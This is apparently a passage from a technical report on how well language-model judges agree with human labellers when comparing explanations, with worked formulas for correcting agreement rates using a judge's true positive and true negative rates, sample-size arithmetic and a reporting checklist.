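where p is the probability that people would call the pair the same and the weights w come from the labelled pairs. Mohta and colleagues did something similar for the different task of rating whether a single reason for a product's classification was good. They trained a model of this type on the 14 ROSCOE scores and measured how well it ranked good reasons above bad ones with Somers' D, which runs from −1 to 1. Most of the bad reasons were ones that they had moved from other examples. The combined score reached 0.62, compared with 0.55 for the prompted model and 0.03 for the best single ROSCOE score.

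These results depended heavily on the choice of test pairs. When the only added bad reasons came from another product in the same task, and so were harder to spot, the combined score fell to 0.29 and the prompted model's to 0.26. On the original reasons alone, 98% of which people had rated as good, the combined score did worse than chance (−0.11), while the prompted model reached 0.23. Pairs made by swapping in explanations of unrelated decisions would probably be too easy a test for comparing explanations.

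## How far do judges agree with people, and what does their error do to the result?

An auditor can find out how often a judge or a fixed score is wrong only by comparing it with labels from people. Researchers have published such checks for judges that match criticisms in peer reviews, compare models' reasons for a verdict, and group answers by meaning, and all report fairly good agreement with people. But a judge can agree well with people overall and still make many false matches, which can greatly change the measured rate of agreement between explanations.

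### Matching criticisms in peer reviews

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 review 4,805 scientific papers and measured how many of its criticisms human reviewers had also made (*Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*). D'Arcy and colleagues later compared their own reviewer with this one.

GPT-4 also did the matching. It listed the criticisms in each review, then compared two lists, named the matching pairs and graded each pair from 5 to 10. In early trials it matched criticisms too readily. People didn't always agree with the pairs it graded 5 ("Somewhat Related") or 6 ("Moderately Related"), so the researchers kept only those graded 7 or higher.

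Two of the researchers checked the lists of criticisms, and three labelled pairs of criticisms without looking at GPT-4's matches:

| Step | Checked on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing the criticisms | 639 reviews | 0.977 | 0.960 | 0.968 |
| Matching them | 12,035 pairs of criticisms, from 760 pairs of reviews | 0.777 | 0.878 | 0.824 |

In the matching step, people confirmed 77.7% of GPT-4's matches (its precision), so about 22% were false, even with the cut-off at 7. GPT-4 found 87.8% of the real matches (its recall) and missed the other 12%. The false matches outnumbered the missed ones, so GPT-4 counted about 13% more matches than people did (0.878/0.777 = 1.13).

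F1 ignores the pairs that the judge and people both call different, so it doesn't give the true negative rate. Most of the 12,035 pairs didn't match. If people matched 5% of them, the published figures imply a true negative rate of about 0.99, far higher than CGBench's 0.45. But many of those pairs were probably easy for a judge to tell apart, such as a complaint about missing citations and one about sample size. Repeated explanations of one loan refusal are all about the same applicant and verdict, so they are more like the pairs in CGBench.

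Liang and colleagues also ran a test that needs no labels. They compared GPT-4's review of one paper with a human review of another paper from the same journal and field. The share of GPT-4's criticisms with a match fell from 30.9% to 0.4%. At a machine learning conference, where they drew the other paper from the same year, it fell from 39.2% to 3.9%. They wanted to know whether GPT-4's criticisms were generic, but the test also checks the judge. An auditor could pair explanations of unrelated decisions, and a judge that found many matches among them would be unusable. Passing the test wouldn't show that the judge can tell A (debts) from C (savings).

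D'Arcy and colleagues found that one human reviewer's comments matched another's 9.4% of the time, while Liang and colleagues found 28.6% for the journals and 35.3% for the conference. The two studies used different papers, but D'Arcy and colleagues' stricter matching rules probably explain much of the gap.

### The same point and the same reason

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (November 2026) come closer to the question of whether two explanations give the same reasons. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, they had models decide whether a person or an AI wrote a document's prose, and which of the two came up with its ideas. Each model listed its observations, and for each one it quoted the document, stated whether the observation pointed to a human or an AI, and explained why.

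Claude Opus 5.5 then compared two models' explanations of the same document in two calls. In the first call, it received the observations and quotations without the justifications, and grouped observations that made the same point. In the second, it received the justifications and decided whether those in each group were based on the same property of the text.

For example, Opus 5.5 attributed a poem about a lonely butterfly to a human because it inverts the usual story of transformation in a way that seemed naive and personal. Suppose another model cited the same inversion and also attributed the poem to a human, but on the grounds that an AI would have added a moral. The two explanations would share an observation but give different reasons, much as B and the explanation about misreported income both cite the 55%.

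Hiding the justifications in the first call should stop the judge from grouping observations just because they support the same verdict. But the judge also saw each model's statement of the decisive factors, which can reveal the verdict. In the poem example, that statement includes the conclusion that the factors point to a human.

The table below shows the results for ideas. The last column is the share of groups in which both models drew the same conclusion for the same reason.

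| Models compared | Same verdict | Same points (F1) | Same conclusion and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.63 |

The models nearly always reached the same verdict and mostly made the same points, but they interpreted those points differently in 24% to 37% of the groups. For prose, the models shared fewer points but interpreted 84% to 88% of those they shared the same way.

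Opus 5.5 wrote one of the two explanations in the first two rows, so self-preference may have raised those scores. The row without Opus 5.5 has the lowest score in the last column, but that may be because GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon agreed less with each other. The study didn't include the crossed comparison that could separate these possibilities.

Two annotators checked the judge's work on 32 documents, of which the second annotator completed 24. Desai and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which, for a yes-or-no question and two raters, is

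AC1 = (p − e) / (1 − e), with e = 2s(1 − s),

where p is the observed agreement and s is the average share of "yes" answers. Unlike kappa, it stays high when nearly all the answers are "yes".

| Question | Two annotators | Judge and annotator 1 | Judge and annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same point, ideas | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Same point, prose | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Same reason, ideas | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
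| Same reason, prose | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

On "same point", the judge appears to agree with each annotator better than the annotators agree with each other, mostly because of the study's design. The annotators audited groups that the judge had already formed, so the judge's answer was always "yes", and its agreement with an annotator is just the share of groups that the annotator accepted. For ideas, the published F1 scores imply that this share was roughly 96% for one annotator and 94% for the other. If they rejected different groups, their agreement with each other would be lower than either figure.

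Seeing a finished group may also make people more willing to accept it. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators validated proposed groupings rather than forming their own. Annotators who started from the two lists, as Liang and colleagues' did, might have grouped the observations differently. The annotators also checked whether the judge had missed any matches among the observations it left unmatched. For ideas, they agreed less with each other on this question, with an AC1 of only 0.69.

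"Same reason" is a better test because the judge could answer yes or no. The judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. With so few documents, differences of a few hundredths mean little.

These scores don't rule out a lenient judge. In the invented set of 100 pairs used earlier to define the error rates, the judge caught only half of the real differences, yet its AC1 would be 0.80 and its F1 would be 0.92. The judge in the authorship study scored 0.77 to 0.87 on AC1 and 0.88 to 0.93 on F1. If its pairs had a similar mix of matches and differences, its true negative rate could have been as low as 0.5. A table of its yes and no answers against the annotators' would show the actual rate.

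### Grouping several answers at once

An auditor with five explanations of one decision may want to know how many give the same reason. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?*, used a judge to make this kind of count for short answers about images. In their benchmark, a language model that can't see an image has to solve a problem by questioning a vision model, which answers each question five times. The judge counts how many of the five answers mean the same as the one the language model receives, and the language model uses that count to decide how much to trust the answer.

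Two experts scored 100 lists of five answers, then settled their differences through discussion. Two Qwen2.5 models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 72 billion, had each judged half of the lists. The judges' scores matched the experts' exactly on 66% of the lists and came within one point on 91%. The quadratic weighted kappa was 0.79. This is

κ_w = 1 − Σ (i − j)² O(i, j) / Σ (i − j)² E(i, j),

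where O(i, j) is the number of lists that the judge scored i and the experts scored j, and E(i, j) is the number expected by chance. Because it squares the differences, an error of two points counts four times as much as an error of one.

Nguyen and colleagues call the judge a robust proxy for people. That may be fair for their purpose, since a rough measure of reliability is enough for the language model. An auditor might need a more exact one. If four explanations cite the debts and one cites the savings, the correct score is 4. A judge that misses the outlier, which is what the auditor is looking for, gives 5, and that still counts as "within one point".

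Some of the errors were also large. The average error was 0.49 points, which adds up to 49 points over the 100 lists. The 25 lists that were off by exactly one point account for 25 of those points, so the other nine wrong lists were off by an average of about 2.7 points each. The published figures don't show whether the judge tended to score too high or too low. Nguyen and colleagues also don't report how often the experts agreed before their discussion, so it is hard to tell whether the 66% agreement is due to a weak judge or a difficult task.

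### Correcting a measured rate

If the judge's error rates are known, an auditor can correct the agreement rate for them. Let p be the true share of pairs that give the same reasons and q the share that the judge calls the same. TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. The judge's "same" verdicts come from matching pairs that it gets right and from differing pairs that it gets wrong:

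q = p × TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR).

Solving for p gives

p = (q + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

In the invented set of 100 pairs, q is 0.86, TPR is 0.95 and TNR is 0.50. The formula gives (0.86 + 0.50 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.80, which is the share of pairs that people called the same. Agreement between two judges, such as the near-identical scores that Qwen3 Plus and DeepSeek-R1 gave in MetaJudge, isn't enough to compute this correction because it gives neither TPR nor TNR.

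CGBench makes a striking example. Queen and colleagues report only the raw rates, so the corrections that follow are arithmetic on their figures and not results of theirs. With 30 examples in its prompt, GPT-4o wrote explanations that the judge matched with the curators' 70.4% of the time. On the hand-reviewed pairs, the judge's TPR was 1.00 and its TNR was 0.45. The corrected rate is

(0.704 + 0.45 − 1) / (1.00 + 0.45 − 1) = 0.154/0.45 = 0.34.

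So if those error rates held, only about a third of GPT-4o's explanations would really match the curators', and not over two thirds.

GPT-4o's raw rate without examples was 48.6%, which the formula corrects to an impossible −14%. A judge with a TNR of 0.45 calls 55% of differing pairs the same, so it would report 55% even if no pair matched. Llama 4's rate without examples, 53.4%, is also below 55%. The error rates from the 40 reviewed explanations therefore can't be right for those two sets. For GPT-4o without examples, the TNR must have been at least 0.51, since the judge called 51.4% of all pairs different.

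An impossible result, such as a negative estimate, is a sign that the error rates don't fit the data. Software that rounds negative estimates up to zero would hide this sign.

### What a lenient judge hides

The share of pairs that the judge calls different is

1 − q = (1 − p) × TNR + p × (1 − TPR).

If the judge never misses a match (TPR = 1), only the first term remains, so a judge with a TNR of 0.45 detects 45% of the real differences. If one model changes its reasons in 10% of repeated explanations and another in 30%, the measured rates would be 4.5% and 13.5%. Both models would look more consistent than they are, and the gap between them would shrink from 20 points to 9.

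The correction can restore the overall rate, but it can't identify which pairs the judge got wrong. An auditor who asks a person to review only the pairs judged different would miss the other 55% of the changes. For example, if a refused applicant was first told about her debts and later about her savings, the judge might have marked that pair "same".

A judge can also report roughly the right rate of differing pairs while flagging mostly the wrong ones. Suppose 5% of pairs really differ, and the judge correctly labels 95% of the pairs that give the same reasons (a TPR of 0.95) and half of the pairs that differ (a TNR of 0.50). It would call 7.25% of pairs different, but 4.75 of those 7.25 points would come from pairs that give the same reasons. About two thirds of the flagged pairs would be false alarms, and the judge would miss half of the pairs that really differ.

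### How many labelled pairs are enough?

The corrected rate inherits the uncertainty in both error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which deals with judges that mark answers right or wrong, therefore calls for intervals that include the error from the labelled set as well as from the main one. A standard approximation for the corrected rate's variance is

[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²,

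where n is the number of pairs in the audit, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled pairs that people call different and the same.

For CGBench, suppose that 20 of the reviewed pairs gave different reasons, and treat the published uncertainty of 0.025 on the 70.4% as a standard error. The corrected 34% then has a 95% margin of about 34 points either way. Nearly all of that comes from the uncertain TNR, whose own 95% interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.66. The table shows how much depends on it, with the TPR fixed at 1:

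| TNR | 70.4% becomes | 48.6% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 34% | Impossible |
| 0.60 | 51% | 14% |
| 0.75 | 61% | 31% |
| 0.90 | 67% | 43% |

So the 34% shouldn't be read as GPT-4o's real agreement with the curators, but the calculation does show that 40 reviewed explanations are far too few to interpret the 70.4%.

More labels shrink the margin of error only up to a point. Even if the TNR were known to be exactly 0.45, the margin would still be 11 points, because dividing by 0.45 more than doubles the ordinary sampling error. If a judge's TPR and TNR add up to barely more than 1, its verdicts hardly depend on whether the pairs match, so more labels can't make its results useful.

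Differing pairs can be expensive to find. If only 5% of the pairs differ, people have to label about 2,000 random pairs to find 100 that do. A cheaper way is to sample separately from the pairs that the judge calls the same and those it calls different, as Liang and colleagues did when they drew 400 of each to measure agreement between annotators. The corrected rate is then

p = q × a + (1 − q) × b,

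where a is the share of the judge's "same" pairs that people also call the same, and b is the share of its "different" pairs that people call the same. Suppose the judge calls 80% of pairs the same. If people confirm 150 of 200 of these and reject the judge's verdict on 10 of 100 of the others, p is 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.62.

This method does not require the TPR or TNR, but a and b depend on the mix of pairs, so an auditor has to measure them again for each audit.

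### Error rates that differ between sets

The TPR and TNR don't depend directly on the mix of matching and non-matching pairs, but they depend on how hard the pairs are to judge. CGBench's reviewers labelled explanations by GPT-4o and Llama 4, so applying the judge's error rates on those explanations to o4-mini's assumes that o4-mini's are equally hard to judge.

A judge's error rates may differ even between two sets of explanations by the same model. Queen and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o's gain from 48.6% to 70.4% came partly from copying the curators' style. Suppose the TNR was 0.90 without examples, which would mean that 43% of the explanations really matched. If the copied style lowered the TNR to 0.52, the judge would report 70.4% even though the true rate was still 43%, and the entire gain would be an artefact. There is no evidence that this happened, but 40 labels pooled from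 two models can't rule it out.

Correcting two models' results with the same error rates can also make the comparison between them worse. Suppose models P and Q both give the same reasons in 70% of pairs. The judge's TPR is 0.95 for both, but its TNR is 0.80 for P and only 0.50 for Q, because Q writes everything to the same template. The judge would label 72.5% of P's pairs and 81.5% of Q's as giving the same reasons. If the auditor corrects both figures with the average TNR of 0.65, they become 62.5% and 77.5%, so the gap grows from 9 points to 15 even though the true rates are equal.

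*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises researchers not to share error rates between models by default and to justify doing so when they do. Liang and colleagues' comparison relies on a shared error rate. They found that GPT-4's criticisms overlapped with a journal reviewer's slightly more than another reviewer's did (30.9% against 28.6%). Their published F1 pools 332 comparisons of GPT-4 with a human and 428 between humans, so it can't show whether the judge made more false matches with GPT-4's criticisms. A small difference in error rates could produce a gap this size.

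### When people disagree

All of these corrections assume that people's labels are correct. In Liang and colleagues' study, two annotators gave the same label to 89.8% of the 800 pairs that three people had labelled. If each annotator errs independently at rate ε, two annotators agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², so ε is about 5%.

Even an error rate this small can make a good judge look poor when few pairs differ. If 950 of 1,000 pairs give the same reasons, an annotator with a 5% error rate labels about 47 of the 50 differing pairs correctly, but also labels about 47 of the matching pairs as different. A perfect judge would disagree with the annotator about those matching pairs, so its measured TNR would be only about 0.50. With an even mix of pairs, it would be 0.95. CGBench's reviewed set seems to have been fairly even, so label errors of this size can't explain a TNR of 0.45.

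Taking the majority label from several people reduces label error. If each of three annotators errs independently 5% of the time, their majority label is wrong less than 1% of the time, and the perfect judge's measured TNR in the uneven set rises to about 0.88.

But two careful readers may disagree without either being wrong, because they apply different standards. For example, they may differ on whether D, which adds the job changes, gives the same reasons as A. A majority vote only records which reading was more common. In the authorship study, annotators could answer "partly", and the researchers counted this as "no". Counting it as "yes" would change the judge's measured accuracy but none of its verdicts. It is therefore better to set the standard first, then keep the individual votes, so that the auditor can measure the judge separately on unanimous and split pairs.

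People's agreement with each other is a natural benchmark for a judge, provided the comparison is fair. Liang and colleagues also compared each annotator with the majority of the three and found an F1 of 88.7%. This score is not directly comparable with the judge's 82.4%, because each annotator's own vote is part of the majority, which raises the score. Even three people tossing coins would each match the majority 75% of the time. The annotators' score also comes from a sample in which half of the pairs were GPT-4's matches, whereas the judge's comes from all 12,035 pairs. A fairer test would compare the judge and one annotator, each separately, with the other two annotators on the same pairs.

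### What to report

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* has a checklist for studies that use judges to estimate a model's accuracy, and most of it also applies to agreement ratings. Researchers should state whether a rate is raw or corrected, which correction they used, how many labelled items they used, and whether they used the same labels for several models. They should also give the judge's two error rates with intervals and explain what their intervals cover, since variation between repeated runs of the judge differs from variation due to the choice of test items.

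Suppose an auditor draws one pair of explanations from each of 1,000 decisions, and the judge calls 86% of the pairs the same. People label random pairs from the same audit until they have 100 that match and 100 that differ. The judge gets 98 of the matching pairs and 60 of the differing pairs right. The raw rate of 86% has a 95% interval of 84% to 88%. Correcting for the judge's errors gives a rate of (0.86 + 0.60 − 1)/(0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.79, with an interval of 73% to 86%. Reporting only the raw rate would put the share of pairs with different reasons at 14% instead of 21%, and would make the estimate look about three times as precise as it is.

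If the judge gives grades, the auditor needs to know how often pairs with each true grade receive each of the judge's grades, rather than just two error rates. A five-point scale has 25 such combinations, so 100 labelled pairs would give an average of only four per combination. This is another reason to ask for a yes or no when that is enough for the audit.

For comparisons between models, the checklist also includes the difference in the judge's TPR + TNR − 1 between the two models' texts, with an interval. If that interval excludes zero, the judge doesn't work equally well on both, and the auditor should label pairs from each model. An interval that includes zero is weaker evidence of equal performance, because a small labelled set can easily miss a real difference. According to the paper, even a modest remaining bias can put the wrong model ahead when two are nearly tied. An auditor who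 finds corrected rates of 79% and 82%, each with a margin of six points, has no good reason to call either model more consistent.
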